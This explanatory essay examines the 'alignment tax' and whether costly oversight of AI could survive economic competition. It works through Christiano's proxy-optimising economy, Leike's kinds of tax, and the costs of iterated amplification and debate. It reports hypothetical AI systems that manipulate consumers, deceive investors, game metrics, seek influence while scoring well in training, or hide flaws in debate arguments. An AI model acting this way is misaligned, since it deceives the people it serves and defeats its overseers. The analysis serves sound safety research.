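# The alignment tax: would costly oversight of AI survive competition across the economy?

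## What is the alignment tax, and why does it matter for a whole economy?

The alignment tax is the disadvantage of an AI system that tries to do what its owner wants, compared with the best alternative system that doesn't. The aligned system may perform worse, need more computing power or money, or launch later. AI safety researchers care about the tax because a company or state that accepts it may have to compete with others that don't, and because AI may come to do much of the work in an economy.

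Suppose a chain of grocery shops wants an AI manager to order stock, set prices and draw up staff rosters. The owners can choose a checked manager, where another AI system examines each important decision and a person reads its findings before anything happens, or an unchecked one that acts at once. The unchecked manager costs less to run and answers a supplier's offer in seconds, while the checked one may take until the afternoon. After a year, the unchecked manager will quite possibly show the higher profit, but the owners cannot easily tell whether that profit came from buying well or from making refunds hard to claim and putting off repairs to the refrigerators. If they choose the checked manager and the owners of a rival chain choose the faster one, they may lose their customers long before any harm from neglect appears in the rival's shops.

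### From one proxy to an economy of them

Reported profit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The owners want a business that will still be sound in ten years, but the accounts can't show that, so they look at quarterly profit. *How proxies fail* (2013), a post on the data and modelling blog mathbabe, describes how well-meaning people come to rely on proxies. They want to know, for example, how well students are learning or how well a company is functioning. This is hard to measure directly, so they settle for standardised test scores or the share price. They know the measure is imperfect and discuss its faults at length.

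Using proxies is reasonable because, as the philosophy paper *Against Proxy* argues, they let people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. The paper examines when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and discusses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that has one function for what people truly value and another for the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell claimed that, under a plausible condition, anyone who keeps maximising the proxy will eventually reduce true value. *Against Proxy* disputes this. The worry about AI needs only the weaker claim that many of the proxies in actual use diverge from their goals when something optimises them hard enough.

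Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, extended the worry from single institutions to society at large. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) uses the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search it for whatever will influence him. Trial and error is no use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, which requires understanding what one is doing and why it should turn out well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier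 to measure than real control over resources.

Institutions will try to harness this power through proxies, Christiano argued, and over time the proxies will fail in ways like these:

| Who | What AI systems raise | How they eventually raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit, as a measure of value to consumers | Manipulation of consumers, capture of regulators, extortion, theft |
| Investors | Returns, and a sense of using them to affect the world | Advisers who deceive them about their impact |
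| Police | Reported security, with fewer complaints | Suppressed complaints, hidden failures, coercion |
| Legislators | The appearance of solving real problems | Persuasive stories, and a public less able to see the problems |

The end state is a proxy-optimising economy, in which AI systems do most of the work and push up proxy measures while the real goals behind those measures are met less well.

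People can repair the damage for a while. A comment under Christiano's essay imagines an AI system that runs a city's traffic lights and has orders to minimise jams. It sends drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. Another system, which has to cut crime, makes the crime report form longer. The commenter expected the mismatch between measure and goal to stay fairly minor, because somebody would soon see through the longer form and patch the system. Christiano agreed about the early stage, but claimed that the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning as the whole grows more complex, so people hand it to AI systems that pursue some measure of their own. In his scenario, people really are getting richer in the meantime, and informed observers can disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong. A state that slows the process down falls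 behind economically and militarily.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described a world where machines do virtually all of the important cognitive work, with perhaps 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. He saw two obstacles to people taking that work back. They would have no comparably efficient alternative, which makes opting out a hard coordination problem, and the AI systems, taken together, might be able to stop them. The lack of an efficient alternative makes the scenario an economic one. A single cautious laboratory can decide to bear a cost, but an economy bears it only if grocery chains, banks and ministries do so one after another, each watching its rivals.

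Christiano supported this scenario with argument and examples, not with data or a formal model, and he did not think it the most likely future. In the discussion under the essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he told Filan that the failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, doubted that a half-broken economy could last. He thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and would largely reverse things like the maximisation of clicks on Facebook. People who had lost the power to reverse such things would go on to lose nearly all control. This is a serious objection to the slow decline that Christiano described, but Shulman's hopeful case assumes that people have fairly well aligned AI and choose to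 use it, and whether they would depends partly on what it costs them.

### Why oversight looks like the remedy

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and claims that a measure that promotes one may work against another. Christiano is concerned with intent alignment, which an AI system has if it is trying to do what its user or owner wants. This definition doesn't require competence, so an intent-aligned AI grocery manager may still order too many lemons.

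In the proxy-optimising economy, the problem starts with the training objective. Roughly, developers score samples of a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score is profit, training strengthens both the refund trick and honest bargaining. A judge who understood how the profit arose would give the trick a lower score, and training would then weaken it. So if the fault lies in the objective, judging the work better corrects it.

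However, the judge has to be very good. Christiano considered developers who train AI on whether people rate videos of the predicted results as acceptable. He thought such systems would probably avoid killing anyone, but that when things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. Better scoring also doesn't rule out a different danger, which he discusses in the second part of his essay. A system might seek influence and score well in training because a good score helps it gain that influence.

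Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, is supervision in which people use AI assistance to judge work they could not judge unaided. In one design, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. For the grocery chain, one assistant might trace the rise in profit to its sources while another looks for customers who tried to get a refund and gave up. In another design, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Because the assistance improves as AI improves, proponents of amplified oversight hope that judgement can keep pace with the work. People can use this assistance to train a system by judging samples of its work (training-time oversight) or to check its actions while it is in use (run-time oversight).

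### Paying the tax or reducing it

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the earliest known use of the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. It records that he attributed the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Christiano described a tension between having AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having AI that is competent. The tax was the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

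The alignment tax compares an aligned system with the best unaligned alternative, so a checked AI manager may be far better than any human manager and still carry a heavy tax. If the tax is zero, the aligned system is as good and as cheap as the unaligned one, and the owners have no reason to deploy anything else. At the opposite extreme, alignment uses up the whole benefit of the system, and the owners must choose between an unaligned AI manager and no AI manager at all. Most discussion assumes something in between. The tax can also be negative, if aligning a system makes it more useful or easier to sell and so pays for itself. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the significant tax researchers used to predict looks increasingly unlikely.

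Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get people to accept it, either by convincing executives and officials that it is worthwhile or by negotiating agreements under which everybody accepts it. The other is to reduce the tax through research, the subject of much of Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*, the published version of the talk. Researchers can try to make algorithms that are easier to align perform as well as the rest, or they can look for equally capable aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use.

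Let *T* be the alignment tax on a system and *W* the most that a firm is willing and able to bear. The firm chooses the aligned system if *T* ≤ *W*. Research lowers *T*, while persuasion, law and agreements raise *W*. Under competition, a firm can't set *W* alone, because *W* depends on the tax its rivals bear. This is one reason Christiano wanted alignment techniques to be competitive, meaning that their users lose little or nothing against rivals who do without them. People disagree about whether oversight with a low tax would be enough to end the pressure to pursue proxies.

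### Different kinds of cost

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written while Jan Leike was leading alignment work at OpenAI, divides *T* into three. One is the performance tax, which is a loss of ability. The unaligned model scores *Z* on some capability, and the aligned model scores *Z′*, which is lower. Developers had usually reported the drop in benchmark scores. Leike preferred to measure the extra computing power the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get from *Z′* back to *Z*. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike put the tax at 40% for a model that must produce four answers on a tenth of tasks, but a reader of the post calculated that it should be 30%, because the average task then takes 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing power.

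Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, Leike guessed that this tax was roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of this effort does not depend on the model's size. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, it took about three for a new model because the team could reuse code and data. He warned against assuming that this improvement would continue, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI-assisted evaluation, and in 2022 they were still developing ways to do it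 well.

Leike also observed that these costs deter firms even without competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses the firm income from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model. Competition makes firms more reluctant to bear these costs because their customers can switch to a rival.

In an economy full of working AI systems, the alignment tax should also include the running cost of checks, which Leike did not list separately. Run-time oversight takes computing power and staff time whenever it examines an action, and the owner pays for it even if the aligned system is as capable as its rival.

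Adding the four together gives a meaningless total. Suppose the grocery chain builds its own manager, which will make a million decisions a year, and an unaligned version would use $1 of computing power per decision. The aligned version is a little weaker and needs two attempts at each decision to catch up (100% more). Checking an attempt costs 20 cents (20%). Development costs an extra $600,000 (60% of a year's computing bill), and the launch slips by three months (25% of a year). These percentages add up to 205%.

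Each attempt now costs $1.20 in computing, including its check, so a decision that takes two attempts costs $2.40. The extra is 140%, compared with the 120% found by addition. The owners could also skip the second attempt, pay $1.20 and accept somewhat worse decisions. Including both the worse decisions and the second attempt that fixes them would count the same loss twice. The one-time payment of $600,000 comes to 60 cents a decision if the manager lasts one year and 12 cents if it lasts five. The three months cost whatever the manager would have earned in that time, which may be little unless a rival chain uses them to sign up the best suppliers. Over five years, a chain with ten times as many decisions would pay about a cent per decision for development, but still 40 cents for checks.

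## Why did Christiano demand that alignment techniques be competitive?

In February 2017, more than two years before his talk on the alignment tax, Christiano published *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017), which asked for alignment techniques that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure technique works acceptably even if an adversary influences the system's environment, and a scalable one works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A competitive technique adds very little cost, loses very little performance and places few restrictions on developers.

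Christiano pointed out that safety by itself is easy, because anyone can build a spreadsheet instead of an AI system. The only question is how much people have to sacrifice for it. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Its developers would need little extra data or computing power, would not have to avoid particular methods, and would not need special engineering for each field of work. A technique would fail the engineering requirement, for instance, if the grocery chain had to pay one team to align the system that orders stock and another to align the system that sets prices.

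The loss from restricting an AI is harder to see than a computing bill. In an interview, Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good. If they refuse whatever they don't understand, they permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could do for them.

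Christiano linked the demand to proxies two years before he wrote *What failure looks like*. He observed in 2017 that developers could already write down a profit-maximising objective for an autonomous corporation, although they could train only very weak agents to pursue it. Maintaining law and order is much harder to turn into an objective. One response is to limit AI to work that people can judge. They could train a system to produce city plans that sound good, but he saw no clear way to train one that plans better than any human, short of spending billions of dollars trying out its ideas. Christiano thought that settling for human-level performance would waste a great deal of value. The restriction would also last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to hold it back.

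### Bearing a cost alone, and guessing its size

Christiano argued that nobody can safely rely on an uncompetitive technique unless others use it too. If reliable control over an AI system makes it less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who wants unaligned AI. Governments might stop developers from lowering their safeguards because others have or may, either by requiring enough investment in alignment or by restricting which systems people may deploy. But Christiano considered such rules very hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries, because a country that holds back its AI industry risks falling behind a less prudent one.

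Christiano conceded that society will be able and willing to pay something for reliable alignment, but the higher the cost, the harder the coordination problem, and he wanted researchers to make that problem as easy as possible. Each reduction in the tax *T* means that laws and agreements have to do less to meet the condition *T* ≤ *W*, where *W* is the most that a firm will bear. This is a good argument for a low tax, but not for insisting on a tax of almost nothing.

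Christiano demanded competitiveness because he thought it was easy to tell whether a technique is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be. If a technique works only when developers avoid a certain method, it clearly isn't competitive in general, but nobody knows how much giving up the method will set developers back. If someone in February 2017 had offered a technique that worked only for neural networks that read text one word at a time, the restriction might have seemed harmless. That June, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that can take in a whole passage at once, and developers have built nearly all large language models on it since.

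When the future is uncertain, researchers can easily persuade themselves that a moderate cost will probably be acceptable. Under a stricter standard, they have to explain why the cost will be negligible, and a weak explanation is easier to spot. For a similar reason, Christiano wanted techniques that work with a very wide range of learning methods. He thought a technique that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in the ones they can't.

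This second argument is about how to do honest research, and it would apply even to a developer with no rivals. It doesn't show that the cost will be high, since a cost that is hard to predict may turn out to be small. A developer who can measure the cost on a working system no longer has to guess it, at least for that system.

Competitiveness also depends on whether a technique is scalable. If it stops working each time the underlying learning improves, developers have to keep paying for new alignment research. Christiano would have accepted this if the research cost little compared with the money spent on making AI more capable, but he thought people would be too optimistic about the cost as well.

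### Sublinear overhead

Alignment will always take some resources, since somebody has to do the research and run the checks. Christiano would therefore count an alignment strategy as a success if the fraction of resources that goes into alignment research and run-time overhead falls toward zero as AI systems become more powerful. The resources needed for alignment would then grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the system itself.

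Let *N* be the size of a system, measured by its cost without alignment, and let *C*(*N*) be the additional cost of aligning it. The overhead is sublinear if *C*(*N*)/*N* approaches zero as *N* grows. If oversight costs *N*^0.8, for example, the ratio is *N*^0.8/*N* = *N*^−0.2, which falls slowly. If oversight always costs a quarter of *N*, the ratio stays at 1/4, so the overhead is not sublinear.

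| Size of system (*N*) | Sublinear cost (*N*^0.8) | As a share of *N* | Linear cost (0.25*N*) | As a share of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 251 | 25% | 250 | 25% |
| 1 million | 63,000 | 6% | 250,000 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 15.8 million | 1.6% | 250 million | 25% |

The test is attractive because it doesn't require knowing *W*. Firms may be willing to bear 10%, or only 1%, but a share that keeps falling towards zero will eventually drop below either figure. If the cost is linear, the share stays constant, and the technique will remain in use only if firms tolerate that share for ever.

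"Eventually" may be a long time, though. A linear cost of 0.1% fails the test because the share never falls, but few firms would care about it. A cost of *N*^0.8 passes, but its share stays above 0.1% until *N* reaches 10^15, a million times the size of the largest system in the table. Until then, a firm would do better with the technique that fails.

The total amount of oversight also keeps growing with the size of the system. In the sublinear case, it grows about 63,000-fold between size 1,000 and size 1 billion. A developer may be able to buy that much more computing power, but probably can't find 63,000 times as many experts. The test also measures resources but not delay. If a person at the grocery chain must approve every price change, the approvals might use a tiny fraction of the budget and still come after a rival has cut its prices.

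### Is the extra cost nearer 1,000% or 0.1%?

Christiano did not claim to know whether alignment could pass his test. In an online discussion from about the same time, another researcher reported trying to convince people that safety and performance would trade off strongly, and Christiano asked for the best arguments. He granted that an aligned system would take more work to build and cost more to run, but asked whether the extra running cost was 1,000% or 0.1%, both of which seemed quite plausible to him. An extra 1,000% would make the aligned system eleven times as expensive to run as its rival, while many firms would not notice an extra 0.1%.

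He wrote that the theoretical question was whether the overhead is linear or sublinear. He had seen no strong argument for linear, and guessed that it was sublinear. He was concerned specifically with preventing failed AI systems from ending up in control of a significant share of the universe's resources. Preventing an explosion, for example, obviously costs something, but he found it less obvious that preventing this kind of failure must be expensive.

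The other researcher expected the most powerful systems to be opaque agents under minimal constraints, with good models of the world and many ways to act on it. He thought that weakening any of these properties for safety would make a system substantially less powerful. Wei Dai, another participant, expected aligned systems to be at a disadvantage because they are more complex. An aligned system needs something at its core that tracks complicated human values, perhaps a human controller, and its developers have to design this part, maintain it and defend it against attack. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't need it. Dai thought alignment was unlikely to come without additional work, and Christiano replied that he was only hoping for the amount of additional work to be sublinear.

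Christiano at first described his goal as a way to turn any AI into an aligned one with a fixed amount of work, however large the original project. Dai thought it obvious that no such method exists, and Christiano conceded that a fixed amount was too much to ask. He now wanted a general recipe for each research programme. Developers would use the programme's hardware, model designs and training algorithms to produce an aligned system that could compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have built. The additional effort would be sublinear in the original effort.

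He suspected such recipes exist for some programmes and not for others. Dai objected that even if there were a recipe for programme A and another for programme B, somebody might still combine A and B into an unaligned system that no aligned system could match. Christiano planned to get A working, then B, and then the combination, starting with the combinations developers seemed most likely to use.

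Christiano also knew of problems he might not be able to solve, including one about translation. A developer can train a model to predict how people will judge a translation, and then search for the text that it rates most highly. He thought that this way of using a model of human judgement could well pose an insurmountable obstacle, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible. Earlier obstacles had come to seem surmountable, but he found it totally plausible that one eventually would not. If that happened, he hoped to state exactly what people cannot do both efficiently and safely.

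Nobody in this discussion had a proof or a measurement. Christiano's guess deserves some weight because he had spent a long time looking for reasons why the overhead must be linear, but it concerned methods that did not yet exist. Researchers later measured how some of this overhead changes with scale.

### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Christiano's test puts research and running costs into one fraction, although a firm may be able to afford one and not the other. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance, cost and date, so that a system can be as able as its rivals and still be too expensive or too late. Two months afterwards, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and divided it into two parts:

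- Training competitiveness is about producing the system. A proposal has it if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford the training procedure without completely throwing away that lead.
- Performance competitiveness is about the finished product. A proposal has it if the resulting system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

Both of Hubinger's tests are looser than Christiano's. Christiano wanted an aligned system that matches the best alternative, whereas Hubinger allowed the careful team to start ahead and use up part of its lead. On performance, Hubinger asked whether the product would fill the economic niches for advanced AI, which it might do even if a rival's product were somewhat better.

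One of the 11 proposals combines *imitative amplification* with occasional inspection. A person answers questions with the help of an AI model, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The person then gives better answers with the improved model's help, and the model learns to imitate those too. Whenever the target of imitation changes, the person also uses the model's help to inspect the model in training for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Together they attack it with difficult inputs and use transparency tools, which are meant to reveal what goes on inside it.

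Hubinger thought that training by imitation would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general-purpose decision-making, but not for fine motor control. At the grocery chain, it might therefore work better for a system that sets prices than for a robot that stacks shelves. The inspections could also make training uncompetitive. If the process doesn't naturally produce models transparent enough to inspect, the model may hardly ever pass, and the developers will lose their lead while they wait.

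With unlimited training, the model would come to resemble an enormous tree of people who consult one another, each handling a small piece of a question. It should be competitive as long as a person can always divide a task that is too hard into easier ones. But if some of the work depends on flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, more computing power would not help, so a proposal could have a very low overhead and still be uncompetitive.

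Hubinger's analysis also shows how the demand for competitiveness can conflict with oversight. The overseer is always at least as strong as the answers that the model learns to imitate, but the model may become stronger than those answers, for example by finding a much more compact way to produce them. Hubinger noted that training competitiveness requires such compression, so meeting the demand removes the guarantee that the overseer is stronger than the model.

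One reader of the proposals doubted that the two kinds of competitiveness were separate. If more training always improves a system, a weak system is just one that hasn't had enough training, and only the rate of improvement matters. Another reader replied that most training setups eventually level off and need better algorithms to improve further. A third pointed out that developers pay for training once, while poor performance is a recurring cost. This may be the most useful reason to distinguish the two across a whole economy, since a single laboratory can pay for training on behalf of thousands of firms, but the system's performance affects every firm that uses it.

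### Is the demand too strict?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, thought the requirements were very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. As he understood it, Christiano's approach is to aim for something that would certainly be sufficient, and to relax the requirements only after finding a fundamental obstacle. But the requirements may be impossible to satisfy even if no one can show that they are. Shah imagined researchers trying for years to build a system they know is robust, without ever succeeding or finding out why they fail. Meanwhile, the systems people train in practice are robust enough not to fail catastrophically. Most of the research would then have been useless.

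His example is about security, but the same could happen with cost. Suppose the best anyone can achieve is a steady overhead of 5%, and firms would be willing to pay it. Researchers who spent ten years trying to push it towards zero would have been working on a problem that didn't need to be solved.

Christiano expected people to call his requirements too demanding. He replied that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, and that he did not yet see any fundamental obstruction. The goals might also turn out to be almost achievable, in which case researchers would only need to weaken them slightly. If there is an obstruction, understanding it would help people prepare institutions for a world where alignment has unavoidable limits.

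Dai had suggested that aligned AI might take more resources for many messy reasons, with no fundamental obstacle to discover. Jessica Taylor, whose post had started the discussion, thought that researchers would notice if this were happening, because a recognisable pattern would appear in less than ten years. They would make aligned versions of many algorithms and find them all weaker, because each left out some source of power. They would then add an aligned form of that source, find that another was missing, and eventually have good reasons to believe that this would never stop. Taylor thought such a result would be close to a fundamental obstruction and about as useful.

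This answers only part of Shah's objection. Researchers in that position would know that alignment adds overhead, but they couldn't easily tell whether a 5% overhead would last or whether another year of work would remove it. Shah was not very confident in his objection. He made it because he was pessimistic about purely conceptual thinking, which he saw as the main way to find a fundamental obstruction, though he acknowledged that such thinking had been very important in a few cases.

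Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, suspected that the strict form of the demand is impossible to meet, in which case aligned AI would need a head start over unaligned AI. According to Taylor, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly hoped that the aligned project would win through a substantial first-mover advantage.

A head start helps more with extra development time than with running costs. If an unaligned system takes two years to develop and alignment adds 25%, a careful laboratory needs a six-month lead, which is an example of what Hubinger calls training competitiveness. But running costs recur with every decision, long after the lead has gone. Not everyone in an economy can have a head start, either. A grocery chain that buys a checked AI manager competes with chains that can buy an unchecked one as soon as somebody sells it.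 Kosoy's alternative could work if the leading laboratory used its lead to stop others from deploying unaligned systems or to find cheaper ways to align them. Otherwise, the lead only postpones the competition that worried Christiano.

### How Christiano's position changed

Christiano kept the demand but came to think more highly of the alternative, which was to solve the coordination problem directly. In the discussion with Dai, he apologised in case he had earlier seemed dismissive of such attempts, and said there was a lot of promising work to do on coordination. He still thought technical research was the more valuable thing for him to do, because it had a reasonable chance of succeeding even if coordination failed, and because convincing evidence that alignment is hard would help persuade AI researchers to coordinate.

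In his 2019 talk, he treated paying the tax as an option alongside reducing it. That position is more lenient than the sublinear test toward a technique with a modest, permanent tax. In his research, he stayed close to the strict approach. At the Alignment Research Center, he and his colleagues wrote down algorithms meant to solve major difficulties in alignment, then looked for cases where the algorithms would do the wrong thing or their requirements might be unachievable.

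*What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives a reason to worry about alignment techniques that put firms at no competitive disadvantage. Around 2018, Christiano and others were proposing forms of amplified oversight. According to the history, their actual engineering work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it differed very little from what someone interested only in more capable AI would have done. The work contributed to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI, although Christiano has argued that the technique was not very important for ChatGPT. The history mainly criticises how researchers justified their work, but it also points to a problem with Christiano's demand. Firms will readily adopt an alignment technique that improves their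 products, and the better products may then intensify the competition that made such a technique necessary.

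## Where do the costs of amplified oversight come from?

Christiano guessed that the overhead of alignment would be sublinear, but whether it is depends on how the oversight works. Two of the best-known designs, iterated amplification and debate, require extra computing power, human labour and time. Developers use some of these resources once, in training, and others each time someone uses the system.

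### Iterated amplification

Suppose the owners of the grocery chain ask an AI model whether this year's rise in profit is sound. One copy of the model splits the question into five smaller ones, about purchases, prices, refunds, wages and repairs. Five more copies each split one of those into five, and the splitting continues until there are four levels below the original question. If each copy counts as one call to the model, the answer takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 calls. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906.

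Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed avoiding running the whole tree by training the model to imitate a human expert's AI-assisted answers. Each round of training needs only one level of splitting, because the copies that help the expert have already learned to imitate the levels below. In the grocery example, this takes six calls per question. After training, the developers discard the tree, and the model answers in a single call.

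Imitation spreads the cost of the tree over later uses. If the developers train on 10,000 questions in each of four rounds, they make 240,000 calls to produce the answers for imitation. If the finished model then handles 10 million questions, this adds 0.024 calls per question. Running the tree every time would add 780 calls per question. The training itself probably costs little compared with building the original model. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, training one model to imitate another's outputs is cheaper than the original training, and far cheaper where the stronger model learned its abilities by trial and error. That comparison is for imitating a single model, and a tree of copies may be harder to imitate.

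Christiano and his co-authors tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, amplification needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computing power per question, because the system had to produce its own answers to learn from. It saved a great deal of expert labour, using tens of thousands of examples instead of tens of millions, because the experts only had to show how to split questions and combine answers.

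These figures are encouraging, but a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human expert, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split up real problems. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this, and expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. The experiment also compared amplification with training on correct answers, and nobody has a stock of correct answers about how to run a grocery chain well for ten years. For the alignment tax, the comparison that matters is with a careless rival that trains its manager on reported profit. Accounting software supplies that figure for almost nothing, and amplification may cost much more than twice as much as training on it.

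### What imperfect imitation loses

Without the unlimited training that Hubinger imagined, a model makes mistakes. If it errs in 1% of calls and any single mistake spoils the final answer, a tree of 781 calls gives the right answer with probability 0.99^781, or about 0.04%. Training level by level doesn't help if each round adds its own 1% of errors, because every new model learns from answers that contain the earlier mistakes.

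This is close to a worst case. Someone who combines five answers can often notice that one of them contradicts the other four. But protecting against mistakes takes extra calls. Asking every subquestion three times and taking the majority answer triples the cost. For important decisions, the owners could also keep one level of splitting when they use the finished model, and pay for six calls instead of one.

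Imitation also removes the visible argument. The trained model may find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole, which Christiano and his co-authors considered important because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient. The owners then get a quick answer about their profits without the separate findings on refunds and repairs that a person could have inspected, so they have to trust that the training worked.

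### What debate costs the debaters and the judge

In the original theory of debate, both AI debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impossibly long calculation to defeat a liar. That would make the method useless in practice.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing and human judgement. In their simplest protocol, a debater writes out every step of its work. The opponent points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of *T* steps, an honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. For a legal contract, a person might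 read a few disputed sentences instead of the whole document.

By Christiano's test, the human part of this cost is sublinear, because the number of judgements stays constant as the task grows. The computing part grows at least in proportion to the task, because an opponent has to follow all of the work to find a mistake in it. The proven limit allows the computing part to rise slowly relative to the task, because it includes a factor of log₂ *T*, which is about 20 for a million steps and 30 for a billion.

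The result depends on demanding assumptions. The debaters must be able to write out an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and they must predict very accurately how people would judge each step. If people's judgements vary, the amount of work also depends on *K*, the largest factor by which a small change in those judgements can affect the final result. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² and the debaters' work with *K*²*T* log *T*, so the saving disappears if the result is very sensitive to such changes.

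A constant number of human answers can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192*d*² log 100 human answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. A separate computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a working system would presumably accept a much weaker guarantee. But the theorem is about how the cost grows, so it doesn't show that debate would be cheap for a firm today.

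*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation consists of *s* simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of each, and the other names an operation that it says is wrong. The judge reads that operation's name, claimed result and two inputs, which takes log *s* + 3 bits. A computation of about a million operations needs 23 bits, and one of about a billion needs 33. This measure leaves out the length of the debate and assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bits also measure human effort poorly, since a judge may need an hour to understand one disputed clause in a contract.

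### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Writing out every step can take a lot of work. For a large piece of software, a debater would have to explain in advance how and why every part works. Debaters can avoid this work by breaking a claim into parts and arguing only about the part in dispute, but this lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake.

Two debaters might argue over whether a large number, the product of two primes, is itself prime. Both can run a quick test that shows it isn't. The dishonest debater claims it is anyway, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. At least one of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with debate.

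*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the task of the second debater. The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover gains almost nothing by challenging any of these probabilities, so hiding a flaw no longer helps it.

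The estimator needs more computing power than the prover to do this well. The limit proved for a whole debate, counted in calls to the prover, is proportional to *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*³/*η*², where *q* is the number of subclaims each claim is split into, *n* the length of the question, *d* the number of levels and *η* the remaining error. The factor *q*2^(3*q*) is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and more than 10 billion for ten. Debates would therefore have to split claims into very few subclaims at a time.

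The method also needs stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a *ρ*% chance of being wrong, where *ρ* measures the instability. To guarantee that answers are nearly always right, *η* has to shrink in proportion to 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), so the cost rises with *ρ*^(2(*d*+1)). A full argument has about *q*^*d* parts, so, leaving the other factors aside, the proven cost is lower than the cost of checking the full argument only if *ρ*² is smaller than *q*. One example in the paper is a majority verdict from medical studies, two-thirds of which favour a drug. Here *ρ* is 4, so *q* would have to exceed 16, and at *q* = 17 the factor *q*2^(3*q*) is about 4 × 10^16. These are upper limits, and trained models may need far less, but so far the theorem gives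 little reason to expect a low tax.

A correction in July 2026 fixed the main theorem, because the earlier version had defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. In the corrected version, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable. A true argument may lose if every way of splitting it up is unstable, so the protocol protects safety by rejecting some good work. The grocery chain would therefore lose performance as well as paying for computing, because the owners might have to turn down a sound plan from the AI manager that depends on a long series of necessary steps.

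### Doing without the second debater

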